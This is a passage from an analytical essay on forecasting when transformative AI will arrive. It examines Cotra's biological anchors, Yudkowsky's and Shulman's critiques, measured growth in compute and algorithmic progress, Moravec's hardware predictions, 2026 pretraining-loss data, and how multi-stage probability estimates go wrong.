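| Evolution | 10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

Later forecasters kept this way of setting the requirement. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Astral Codex Ten describes as an updated version of Bio Anchors, added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, but it still started from an amount of training compute that would be enough with 2020 methods. GATE, a 2025 model of automation and economic growth from the research group Epoch AI, also makes the work AI can do depend on effective compute, and someone has to specify the amount at which AI can do everything. When these models roughly agree with Cotra about the requirement,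 they don't provide independent evidence that she was right.

### What biology leaves out

Yudkowsky thinks Cotra repeated Moravec's mistake with a different quantity. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he combines his three factors into two lines. The computing available rises, the computing needed to build a general intelligence falls as people learn more, and the machine arrives when the lines cross. He argues that the brain doesn't help us estimate the growth of knowledge or the computing needed at each level of it, because evolution built the brain by methods very unlike ours.

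He illustrates this with a joke law under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if we knew the law was true, we couldn't work out when the world would end, because we don't know today's required IQ. An exact rate can't give us a date without a starting point, and he thinks biology can't provide one.

His better example comes from the history of AI. In 2006 the film rental company Netflix offered a million dollars for the best program to predict how its customers would rate films. The leading entry in 2007 averaged the results of 107 separate models. Today a team with that much computing would probably train one large network, but at the time nobody knew how to get much out of a bigger one. Extra computing helps only people who have a method that can use it, and a forecaster in 2006 could not have learned from the brain when such a method would turn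 up.

Yudkowsky also argues that estimates like Cotra's are probably too high, because they assume the most efficient method known at the time. Somebody in 1960 who had unlimited computing but knew almost nothing about minds might have had to rerun evolution, which would take perhaps 10^43 FLOP by the estimate he remembers. By 2020 people knew how to train networks with gradient descent, which works out from each error how to adjust every parameter. In his view this had already lowered the computing required by ten orders of magnitude from the evolution figure, towards what a single brain uses, and he expected further discoveries to keep lowering it.

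Cotra allowed for better methods by assuming that the computing needed for a fixed result halves every two to three years. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky tests this assumption against the past. If it had always been true, a team using only the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players in 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much computing, which is very hard to believe. But Cotra's halving time applies only to steady improvement, which she distinguishes, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reprints, from breakthroughs that make an impossible task feasible. So the Go example shows that a breakthrough can be worth far more than decades of steady improvement, and forecasters still have no way to say when the next one will come.

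### Pricing one route

Karnofsky replied that Bio Anchors doesn't assume developers will build AI the way evolution built brains, or even with the neural networks of 2020. It estimates the cost of one route, and he treats that estimate as a bound. He also quoted Cotra's warning that her model probably overestimates the chance of transformative AI in the short term, around 2025, when a lack of data, testing or regulatory approval could hold developers back. She thought it probably underestimates the chance in the long term, around 2075, because somebody might have found a completely different route by then.

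This is a good answer to the objection that she assumed a particular method, but how much it helps depends on the anchor. Evolution produced human brains, so there is some reason to think 10^41 FLOP and a rich enough environment would be sufficient, but a limit that high is almost no use to a forecaster. The anchors based on brain-sized networks give much more useful limits, but only if training such a network would work.

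Yudkowsky doubted that the route behind Cotra's estimate would work, which created a problem that he admits in his dialogue. If the route might not work at all, her estimate could be too low, so he couldn't also say that it was obviously too high. He settled on two separate claims, that the biological estimate is very weak evidence about when AI will arrive, and that he had other reasons to expect it well before 2050.

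### The input that changed most

Carl Shulman, who had written with Bostrom about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, defends forecasters' attention to computing. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he lists three inputs to AI progress: computing, research effort, and time. Computing has grown by many orders of magnitude and research effort by only a few. He also thinks hardware growth explains more of the progress than growth in research effort, partly because faster machines let researchers run more experiments and discover methods that work only on a large scale. He thinks forecasters should use all three inputs but spend the most effort on computing.

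The huge growth in training compute since 2012 supports him. But Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment theorist, objected that a constant amount of research doesn't mean constant knowledge, because discoveries accumulate even when the number of researchers stays fixed. She doubted that ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, could have competed with GPT-3 on any amount of hardware.

Mark Xu, another commenter, suggested how both could be right. Each method improves with more computing power up to some point and then gains very little. Much of the benefit of a new method is that it keeps improving past the point where the old one levels off. The two may work about equally well on small computers, so the new one looks important only once computers are more powerful.

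Christiano's figures for chess fit this picture well. The program Fritz won the world computer chess championship in 1995. An entrant could have won that year for about a fiftieth of what the winner spent on computing by using modern software, or for less than a thousandth by using modern hardware, so hardware made the larger difference. Software matters more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old software barely improves with that much more computing.

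Shulman's reply is therefore a good reason to follow computing when forecasting how fast AI will improve, but it doesn't justify the anchors. Kosoy pointed out that if every method eventually stops improving, the networks of 2020 might have stopped long before they reached the size of a brain. Cotra's formula would then estimate the computing needed to train a network that wouldn't work.

### What the networks did next

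So far they have not stopped, and no new paradigm has replaced them. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main break in the trend came in about 2024, when developers began letting models reason at length before answering. These models were still neural networks, but they used more compute to run on each problem, and Cotra's formula for training leaves that compute out.

Yudkowsky's essay contains a smaller test of the same question. He gave mixture of experts as an example of a discovery that could upset Cotra's calculation, though he didn't expect it to prove useful. Many large models now use this technique, which activates only some of their parameters at a time. It reduced the compute needed to train and run models, much as Cotra's allowance for better methods would suggest, and forecasters could keep counting FLOP.

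In measurements since 2020, the computing used for the largest training runs grew about 3.6-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten, and better methods made each FLOP about three times as useful every year. If both rates hold for six years, computing grows about 2,200-fold and each FLOP becomes about 700 times as useful. Shulman was narrowly right that computing contributed more, and Yudkowsky was right that the computing requirement would fall quickly as knowledge grew.

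The contributions of better methods and more computing may be hard to separate. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain from better methods may come from better training data and from a few discoveries that help more as computing grows. If so, a developer with little computing gets much less than a threefold gain each year. Some of the gain attributed to knowledge would then come from scale, as Shulman suspected, and multiplying the two factors would give a less reliable figure for effective compute.

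With that caution, the same rates can be used to place today's AI roughly among the anchors. GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train. Six years of growth at 10.7-fold a year brings the largest models of 2026 to about 10^29 FLOP, measured by what 2020 methods would have needed for the same result. This is more than ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet nobody has built AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The lifetime anchor therefore looks less likely than before, though its distribution has a long tail of higher values. The models are still nearly a factor of 100 below the short-horizon median and more than five orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon median.

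Networks would have improved in much the same way since 2020 if the true requirement were 10^31 or 10^38, so their steady improvement is not evidence that the brain gave Cotra the right figure. Yudkowsky was too pessimistic about how far networks would go, but he was probably right that AI would arrive well before the 2050s. As Astral Codex Ten explains, he thought that either networks would succeed quickly or somebody would find a better method while they were failing, and networks have been succeeding quickly.

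There is some evidence about H, though people disagree about how to read it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a person. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* (2025) gives GPT-4 an 80% chance of finishing a task that takes a person one minute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same chance at fifteen minutes. By early 2026, models were completing tasks that take a person several hours. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the short-horizon anchor is wrong, because models can now do nearly everything that takes a person a few seconds and this hasn't been enough.

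That conclusion confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the tasks it learned from. Cotra's H describes feedback during training, and she expected that some skills learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. The AI Futures Project guessed in 2025 that about 90% of a model's training consisted of predicting the next token and 9% of simple coding problems and short essays. If models trained mainly on short tasks can work for hours, a short horizon may be enough for much more than Cotra feared. Developers have also begun to train models on longer tasks and reward them only for the final result, so some of the improvement may come from longer horizons.

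## Turning a computing requirement into a date

To turn a training requirement into a date, a forecaster compares the effective compute that developers need with the amount they already have, and works out how long growth will take to close the gap. If effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, then

years to wait = log10(compute needed / compute available) / log10(g)

This is Bostrom's formula with a yearly growth factor instead of a doubling time. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train. A requirement of 10^35, a little above Cotra's median for a brain-sized network with a medium horizon, left a gap of twelve orders of magnitude. At the growth Cotra expected, 3.6-fold a year, the wait is

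12 / log10(3.6) = 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years

and at the 10.7-fold growth that followed, it is

12 / log10(10.7) = 12 / 1.029 = 11.7 years

Developers would therefore have enough in about 2042 at the slower rate and in about 2032 at the faster one. Here is the same calculation for the median of each of Cotra's anchors, starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020:

| Anchor | Requirement (FLOP) | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
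|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3×10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3×10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

Each order of magnitude takes 1.8 years at the slower rate and just under a year at the faster one, so the choice of anchor matters less when growth is fast. Moving from a short horizon to a long one delays the date by 13 years at the slower rate and 7 at the faster, while switching between the two rates moves the date for a twelve-order gap by 10 years. Astral Codex Ten therefore overstates the case when it argues that, over a gap this wide, the choice of horizon hardly matters compared with the growth rate.

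The table also assumes constant growth. Cotra instead expected spending to rise quickly until the mid-2020s and more slowly after that, which helps explain why her published median was in the early 2050s rather than 2042.

### What the growth consists of

Effective compute grows for four reasons, and their yearly growth factors multiply:

g = spending × FLOP per dollar × length of training run × algorithmic progress

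Spending is the money a developer puts into chips and data centres for training. FLOP per dollar rises as chips get better and cheaper. The length of a training run matters because the same chips do twice as many FLOP for one model in six months as in three. Together these three factors determine the growth in the actual number of FLOP. Algorithmic progress then lets developers achieve more with each FLOP.

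Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's expectations with Epoch AI's later measurements. It draws on John Crox's 2025 assessment of Tom Davidson's update to her model. In the table below, the expected figure for actual computing follows from the other two expected figures.

| Yearly growth factor | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Actual computing (spending, price and length of run) | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
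| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

Cotra and Davidson's forecast for growth in effective compute and Epoch's measurement of growth in computing alone are both 3.6, but this is a coincidence. The figures describe different quantities, so the match doesn't show that the forecasters were exactly right.

They were close on spending and price, which is impressive because it meant predicting in 2020 how much companies would spend on data centres over the next few years. They left out the length of training runs, which probably accounts for most of the difference between 2.8 and 3.6. This omission matters much less than the error about methods. Cotra's twelve-order gap would have closed in 17.9 years instead of 21.6 if she had got only the growth of actual computing right, and in 13.1 if she had got only algorithmic progress right.

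Crox's figures differ somewhat from those in the table. He puts the growth in Davidson's original model at about 2.5-fold a year and the measured growth at about 12-fold. Twelve orders of magnitude take 30 years at 2.5-fold growth, ending in 2050, so Cotra's forecast as a whole was closer to 2.5-fold growth than to 3.6-fold.

Some of these factors can't keep growing at their recent pace. If training runs last three months and get 30% longer every year, in just over five years they will last a full year. By the end of a run that long, the chips and methods it started with will be out of date. Crox puts the growth in spending at about 2.5-fold a year, which turns a budget of $1 billion into one of $100 billion in five years. Companies might pay that once if they expected to earn it back, but they can't keep multiplying their spending by 2.5 every year for another decade. Improvements in chips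 and methods depend on research, so it is harder to say where they will stop.

### A rate taken from image classifiers

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six programs for classifying images, published between 2012 and 2019, and trained each one until it matched AlexNet's 2012 accuracy. The newest, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 1/44 as much computing as AlexNet. Over the seven years, the computing required halved about every 16 months.

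Cotra also had other evidence. The time commercial software took to solve a standard set of optimisation problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Katja Grace studied six areas of computing in 2013, and Paul Christiano summarised her results for Cotra as halving times of 13 to 36 months.

Cotra then chose a slower rate, with a halving time of two to three years. Image classification has a clear score that thousands of researchers can work to improve, but nobody could work directly on reducing the computation needed to train a transformative model, because no such model existed. Better methods would have to come from work on other problems and might not carry over.

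The argument was sensible, but it pushed Cotra's estimate in the wrong direction. The 16-month halving time from the study of image classifiers means 1.7-fold progress a year, and her adjustment lowered this to about 1.3. The measured rate is 3.0. On a logarithmic scale, her adjustment accounts for about a third of the error, and the study's figure accounts for the rest.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest of the error to the choice of task, matching AlexNet, which was easy by 2020. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy tasks, where people have already found most of the improvements, and hard ones.

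How much computing an algorithm saves may also depend on the size of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture of experts reduces the computing needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25 FLOP. A researcher who tested it only on small runs would think it barely helped. AlexNet took about 10^18 FLOP to train, so a study of programs that match its performance could easily miss improvements of this kind.

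More recent estimates agree surprisingly well. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that methods improve about fourfold a year, a halving time of 6 months. Hans Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware, to estimate an improvement of about threefold a year, a halving time of 7.5 months.

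But the three figures measure different things. Epoch AI's figure is for training, while the price users pay for a model mostly reflects the cost of running it. A developer can make a model cheaper to run without making it cheaper to train, for example by training a small model for longer than usual. Amodei's figure is an informed guess. And Epoch AI attributes the threefold yearly fall in development cost to better data as well as better training techniques. A forecaster can reasonably use the threefold figure, but its agreement with the other two shouldn't add much confidence.

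### What Moravec predicted

A brain-based forecast can be wrong about more than the growth rate. The oldest well-known forecast of this kind is in Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a description of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the book predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2010, and Moravec moved the date to 2040 in 1999. Yudkowsky also gives 2010 as Moravec's date for AI.

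In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Christiano calls this a misreading and quotes the passage he thinks it comes from. In that passage, Moravec puts the power of "a humanlike computer" at 10 teraops, or 10^13 operations per second. He wrote that if progress continued at the same rate, a $10 million supercomputer would be that fast before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The passage gives dates only for hardware. Based on the surrounding text, Christiano thinks Moravec expected AI to transform the world somewhere between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error.

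Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed Moravec's book and found a forecast that personal computers would match the brain's computing power in 40 years, around 2028. Moravec also seemed to expect machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, by about 2038. He imagined that the robots of that time would reason far better than people but would see and move only about as well. Another commenter insists that the 40-year forecast was for intelligent machines, not only for the computers to run them.

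The passages they quote support Christiano on 2010, which is Moravec's date for an expensive supercomputer. The date they give for intelligence is vague, somewhere between the late 2020s and the late 2030s. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have improved his argument between 1988 and 1998, as his earlier prediction came to look less likely. That is possible, but the 1988 book already distinguished between a supercomputer in 2010 and a personal computer in 2030.

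Moravec's 1998 paper is less disputed. The writer Gwern Branwen points out that it predicts only when $1,000 will buy a brain's worth of computing. Moravec drew several trend lines, and only the steepest reached that point as early as 2020 or 2021. In Gwern's reading, serious research can begin only once researchers have that hardware. But Moravec also wrote that the growth of computing power sets the pace for intelligent machines, so he can't have expected them to arrive very long after the hardware.

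### Good on hardware, untested on ability

The table gives the main brain-based forecasts. The AI dates come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and Astral Codex Ten, except the date for Moravec's 1988 forecast. Shane Legg, who predicted AGI by the same method at about the same time as Kurzweil, later co-founded DeepMind.

| Forecast | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Hardware date | AI date | Position in December 2026 |
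|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10 million machine before 2010, $1,000 machine by 2030 | Disputed: 2010, about 2028 or about 2038 | Hardware early, later AI dates still open |
| Moravec, 1998 and 1999 | 10^14 | Cheap computers in the 2020s | 2040 | Hardware roughly on time, AI date open |
| Kurzweil, about 2000 | 2×10^16 | Cheap computers in the 2020s | Late 2020s | Hardware behind, AI date open |
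| Legg, about 2000 | – | – | Late 2020s | AI date open |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10^15 | Forecast training compute instead | 2050 to 2053 | Growth far too slow, AI date looks late |
| Cotra, 2022 | – | Forecast training compute instead | 2040 | AI date open |
| Davidson, 2023 | – | Forecast training compute instead | 2040 to 2043 | Growth far too slow, AI date open |

Moravec's hardware forecasts were very good. In 2003 Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Apple desktop computers into a machine that did 10^13 FLOP/s and cost about $5 million, half the price he had forecast and several years before his deadline. In 2020 Microsoft released the Xbox Series X, a $499 games console that does slightly more than 10^13 FLOP/s, about ten years before his date for a $1,000 computer with that speed. By about 2025, consumers could buy a graphics card that reached his higher estimate of 10^14 for around $2,000.

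Kurzweil's brain estimate, 2×10^16, was 200 times as high, and nobody sells that much computing for $1,000. Even the Rubin chip, which costs far more, exceeds that figure only when it uses 4-bit numbers. Both men expected cheap hardware in the same decade, so their results differ mostly because they started with different brain estimates.

None of this shows that the forecasters were right about intelligence. A university could afford a computer that performs 10^13 operations per second by 2003, but for more than fifteen years afterwards nobody had a program for it that could do most of what people do. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Vanessa Kosoy uses this to argue against brain-based forecasts in general. If researchers quickly find the best methods for whatever hardware they have, and if Moravec was right about the brain, then human-level machines should have appeared long ago, so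 one of those assumptions must be false. Moravec's brain estimate may have been too low, or researchers may need many years of experiments on powerful computers, or training may need so much more computing than running that the date when hardware can run a human-level machine is a poor guide to when one will be built.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* rates the method much more favorably, describing its record as surprisingly good. It singles out Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, whose predictions seem to hold up well against what their contemporaries would probably have said. A date in the late 2020s, which many people found absurd in 2000, now looks quite reasonable. By late 2025, the most optimistic AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were naming dates such as 2027 and 2028.

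There are two reasons to discount this verdict. First, it gives 2010 as Moravec's original date for AGI, which would make his first forecast a clear failure, and he does better only if one accepts Christiano's or Kokotajlo's reading. Second, someone who knew nothing about brains could have looked as prescient as Kurzweil and Legg by following Platt's law, a joke discussed in Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which says that every forecast of strong AI puts it 30 years after the forecast is made. In 2000, that rule would have given 2030. Cotra's 2050 was also 30 years away when she published it. To show that estimating the brain's computing helped, the forecasts based on it would have to beat this rule, and it is too early to tell whether they do.

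### Running the model again

Astral Codex Ten concluded in a February 2026 retrospective on Bio Anchors that Cotra had got nearly everything right except her figure for algorithmic progress. Her critics had focused on other parts of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist, for example, argued that the forecast amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He mentioned only in passing what turned out to be the better criticism, that little research supported her figure for algorithmic progress.

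Davidson's 2023 model supports this conclusion. According to Astral Codex Ten, it moved Cotra's median from 2053 to 2043 by accounting for AI speeding up its own development. When Crox put Epoch's measurements into the model, it gave a date of about 2030, close to what many forecasters now believe. The method seems to have been sound and only needed better growth rates.

But Crox also changed the requirement. The measured growth rates alone moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the training compute required from 10^36 FLOP to 2×10^32, both measured with the methods of 2022, would alone have moved the date to 2032. Together, the two changes moved it to late 2028. His figure of about 2030 is an average over more and less aggressive versions.

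Crox based the lower requirement on existing AI systems, not on the brain. He guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research work, and he estimated that they had used about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's model assumes that going from 1% to 100% automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, so Crox could extrapolate from 2.5% to the amount needed to automate the rest. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to base on data. If he had chosen 1%, the requirement would have been higher and the date later.

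So the corrected growth rates account for only about half of the improvement. The rest comes from replacing Cotra's biological requirement with a guess about the AI of 2024. The AI Futures Project has made a similar change in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The model keeps effective compute but sets the requirement by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, on the grounds that this is now better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

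The comparison with 2030 is also weak because 2030 is itself a forecast. Epoch's measurements show that Cotra's growth rate was wrong, but nobody can check her requirement until somebody builds transformative AI. If the true requirement is 10^38 FLOP, a model with perfect growth rates and her median requirement would still give a date several years too early, and nobody could detect the error today.

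### When the trend itself changes

All these calculations extrapolate a past growth rate. In November 2026, new data from OpenAI suggested that part of the trend had changed sharply within a few months.

Before a language model learns to follow instructions or solve problems, developers train it to predict text, a stage called pretraining. They measure how well the model predicts by its loss, also called log-perplexity. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token, based on the tokens before it, in a text it hasn't seen. A lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure to compare models and set common safety standards, and he published OpenAI's results.

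*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the results for METR, where Cotra now works. OpenAI had tested 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on the same sample of its own code. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. If OpenAI measures loss in natural logarithms, the probability that a typical model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before February 2026 and by 17% a year afterwards.

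Such a speed-up is surprising. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in effective compute should produce a curve that slowly flattens.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the recent rate reflects OpenAI catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, the company solved the problem and released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of research. It could then quickly use all the computing it had acquired in the meantime. If this is right, the recent rate is temporary, and the average over the whole period is a better guide. Between late 2022 and late 2026 the loss fell by a little under 0.05 a year, about twice the old rate but less than a third of the new one.

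The early part of the curve looks odd enough to need an explanation. As Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have nearly the same loss. Nobody who used both would think them equally capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from letting models reason before they answer. The measurements are also open to doubt. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI admits that the code sample is small.

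Loss also misses a large part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published a similar curve for Anthropic and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and reward. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR also found that OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how one fits the lines, and that Anthropic's seems to have fallen faster in 2026 too, but less clearly. METR found no sudden change at the same time in two broad indices of what models can do, one from Epoch and one of its own.

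Those abilities had begun to improve faster earlier, at around the time reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI found this speedup in three of the four measures of ability it looked at. The fourth didn't speed up, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't concentrated on. So ability sped up while OpenAI's pretraining was barely growing, and when pretraining later sped up, ability didn't jump to match. A single growth rate for effective compute smooths over both changes, which makes it useful for a forecast over ten or twenty years but a poor guide to any particular two-year period.

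METR investigated Anthropic and found more direct evidence that progress there has sped up. Between October 2025 and October 2026, its models' abilities improved about twice as fast as in the year before, as measured by the company's own version of Epoch's index. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that AI doing research was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. Outsiders can't check this, because the published report leaves out most of the evidence the investigators found most informative.

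Cotra estimates that if computing keeps growing at the old rate, methods have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the growth of effective compute. Epoch's figures give a similar answer. Computing contributes 0.56 orders of magnitude a year and methods contribute 0.48, or 1.03 in total. If computing's contribution stays the same, doubling the total to 2.07 requires methods to contribute 1.51, a little over three times as much as before. Cotra guesses that AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work about tenfold to achieve this, because experiments also need computing, which AI doesn't add to, and because the easiest discoveries come first. Staff at Anthropic informally put the figure at about twelvefold.

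Davidson's model has included this feedback since 2023, but he writes in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that the effect is already much larger than he had expected. The growth rates measured between 2020 and 2025 are too low for the years ahead if he and Cotra are right, and too high if spending stalls first.

The calculation can account for such changes by treating each period separately. Six years of 10.7-fold annual growth covered 6.2 of the twelve orders of magnitude, leaving 5.8 at the start of 2026. At the same rate, the remainder would take another 5.7 years, until late 2031. If growth doubles to about two orders of magnitude a year, it would take 2.8 years, until late 2028. If growth falls back to the 3.6-fold annual rate that Cotra expected, it would take 10.5 years, until the middle of 2036.

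## Stating what is not known

Nobody can know how fast effective compute will grow, and nobody knows the size of the gap, so careful forecasters put probabilities on both. This is hard, and even good forecasters repeat a few mistakes.

### Probabilities for the brain and for training

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that the task requires more than 10^21 at under 10%. That leaves perhaps 40% between the two figures, and his summary doesn't say how that probability is spread. He finds the arguments for numbers below his main range of 10^13 to 10^17 stronger than the arguments for numbers above it. But he points out that showing that an amount is enough is generally easier than showing that it is required, so the low side may look better supported than it is. The experts he consulted had no consensus.

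Six orders of magnitude sounds like hopeless ignorance, but it does limited damage to a date. At the 3.6-fold yearly growth in effective compute that Cotra expected, crossing them takes

6 / 0.556 = 10.8 years

and at the measured 10.7-fold growth it takes

6 / 1.029 = 5.8 years

This assumes that the requirement rises in proportion to the brain estimate. In Cotra's formula for a brain-sized network it rises faster, so a range of six orders of magnitude in the brain estimate becomes a range of nearly eleven in the requirement. Covering that range takes 19 years at the slower rate and more than 10 at the faster.

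Cotra expressed her uncertainty about training as a weighted mixture. If w is an anchor's weight and P(x) is the chance that x FLOP would be enough if that anchor were right, then

chance that x is enough = w1 × P1(x) + w2 × P2(x) + ...

At x = 3×10^34, the median for a brain-sized network with a medium horizon, that anchor contributes 15 percentage points, half of its 30% weight. The human lifetime and short horizon anchors contribute nearly all of their combined 25 points, the genome contributes more than half of its 10, and the long horizon and evolution add very little. The total is a little under half, so the median of the whole mixture is close to the median of this one anchor. Astral Codex Ten reports that deleting all the other anchors barely changes the result. The other anchors widen the forecast, but their effects on the median mostly cancel out.

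*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the model's 2020 results as roughly a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Cotra was open about how unsure she was of the requirement, but in effect she allowed for much less uncertainty about how fast developers would approach it.

### Fixed values for the inputs that matter most

Cotra's model used a distribution for the training requirement but single values for the rates at which computing gets cheaper and methods improve. Two years later Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that the single values made the model overconfident. He wanted distributions for these rates too, with the distributions changing over time.

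Hobbhahn also tried his own inputs. He assumed faster improvement in methods and an AI model that needs somewhat less computing than a brain, whereas Cotra had assumed it needs ten times more. He gave the genome anchor a weight of 1% and the evolution anchor 3%. The median moved from about 2052 to 2036, or to 2032 with his more aggressive settings. His personal median was 2041, with a wider spread to allow for wars, economic crises and other factors missing from the forecasting model.

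Nostalgebraist had made a related complaint, that a complicated model can depend almost entirely on one or two numbers. A sensitivity analysis is the usual way to find them. The forecaster changes one input at a time and sees how far the answer moves. Here is a simple one for a requirement of 10^35 FLOP, which gives 2042 with Cotra's expected growth:

| Input changed | Values tried | Date |
|---|---|---|
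| Brain estimate | 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP/s | 2038 to 2045 |
| Halving time for methods, Cotra's values | 2 to 3.5 years | 2040 to 2043 |
| Halving time for methods, Hobbhahn's aggressive values | 1 to 1.3 years | 2036 to 2038 |
| Halving time for methods, as later measured | about 7.6 months | 2033 |

Astral Codex Ten suggests that distributions would have let a formal analysis identify the crucial inputs. The table makes this doubtful. With Cotra's own values, better methods move the date by less than three years, so they look less important than the brain estimate. Even Hobbhahn's aggressive values fall well short of what Epoch AI later measured. A sensitivity analysis identifies an important input only if someone has already given it a wide enough range, and people tend to give narrow ranges to inputs they haven't thought much about.

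Cotra discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers change them. Her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely.

### Multiplying ten uncertain steps

Some forecasters list the steps an outcome requires and multiply their probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, then an engineer at OpenAI, did this in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), written for a contest run by Open Philanthropy. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI would be doing nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour.

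| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
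| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| A depression doesn't derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Without the five possible derailments it would still be only 1.1%.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities is correct if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Forecasters often fail to imagine this properly. Suppose a project has five steps with a 50% chance each. If the steps are independent, all five succeed 3% of the time. Now suppose they all depend on whether AI research in general goes well, which has a 50% chance, and that each step has a 90% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but all five now succeed about 30% of the time. Once four have succeeded, the fifth has about a 90% chance.

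*Multiple stage fallacy* describes how the election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into stages. By late March Trump had passed four of them, and Silver's reasoning implied at most a 50% chance of passing each of the remaining two, or at most 25% for both. Prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the nomination, and he won it. His early successes were evidence that Silver had misjudged the race, so they should have raised the probabilities for the later stages.

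Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say their probabilities are conditional, and some clearly are. For example, they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because a country that saw a rival build such a machine might lash out. So it would be unfair to say they simply treated the steps as independent.

Their result is still very sensitive to moderate changes in the ten probabilities. These multiply to 0.4%, the same as ten steps at about 58% each. If every step had an 80% chance, the product would be 11%, and at 90% it would be 35%. An author who is moderately too pessimistic about each step, perhaps for the same reason every time, ends up far too pessimistic about the whole. The lowest probability, 16%, also depends on an estimate of 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, which is 100,000 to a million times what Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. Raising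 it to 80% would multiply the final result by five.

The 0.4% estimate and Cotra's probabilities describe different events, so they shouldn't be compared directly. A machine that can do all office work but has no cheap robot body wouldn't meet the definition behind the 0.4% estimate, although it would probably transform the economy.

### A wide range with the wrong centre

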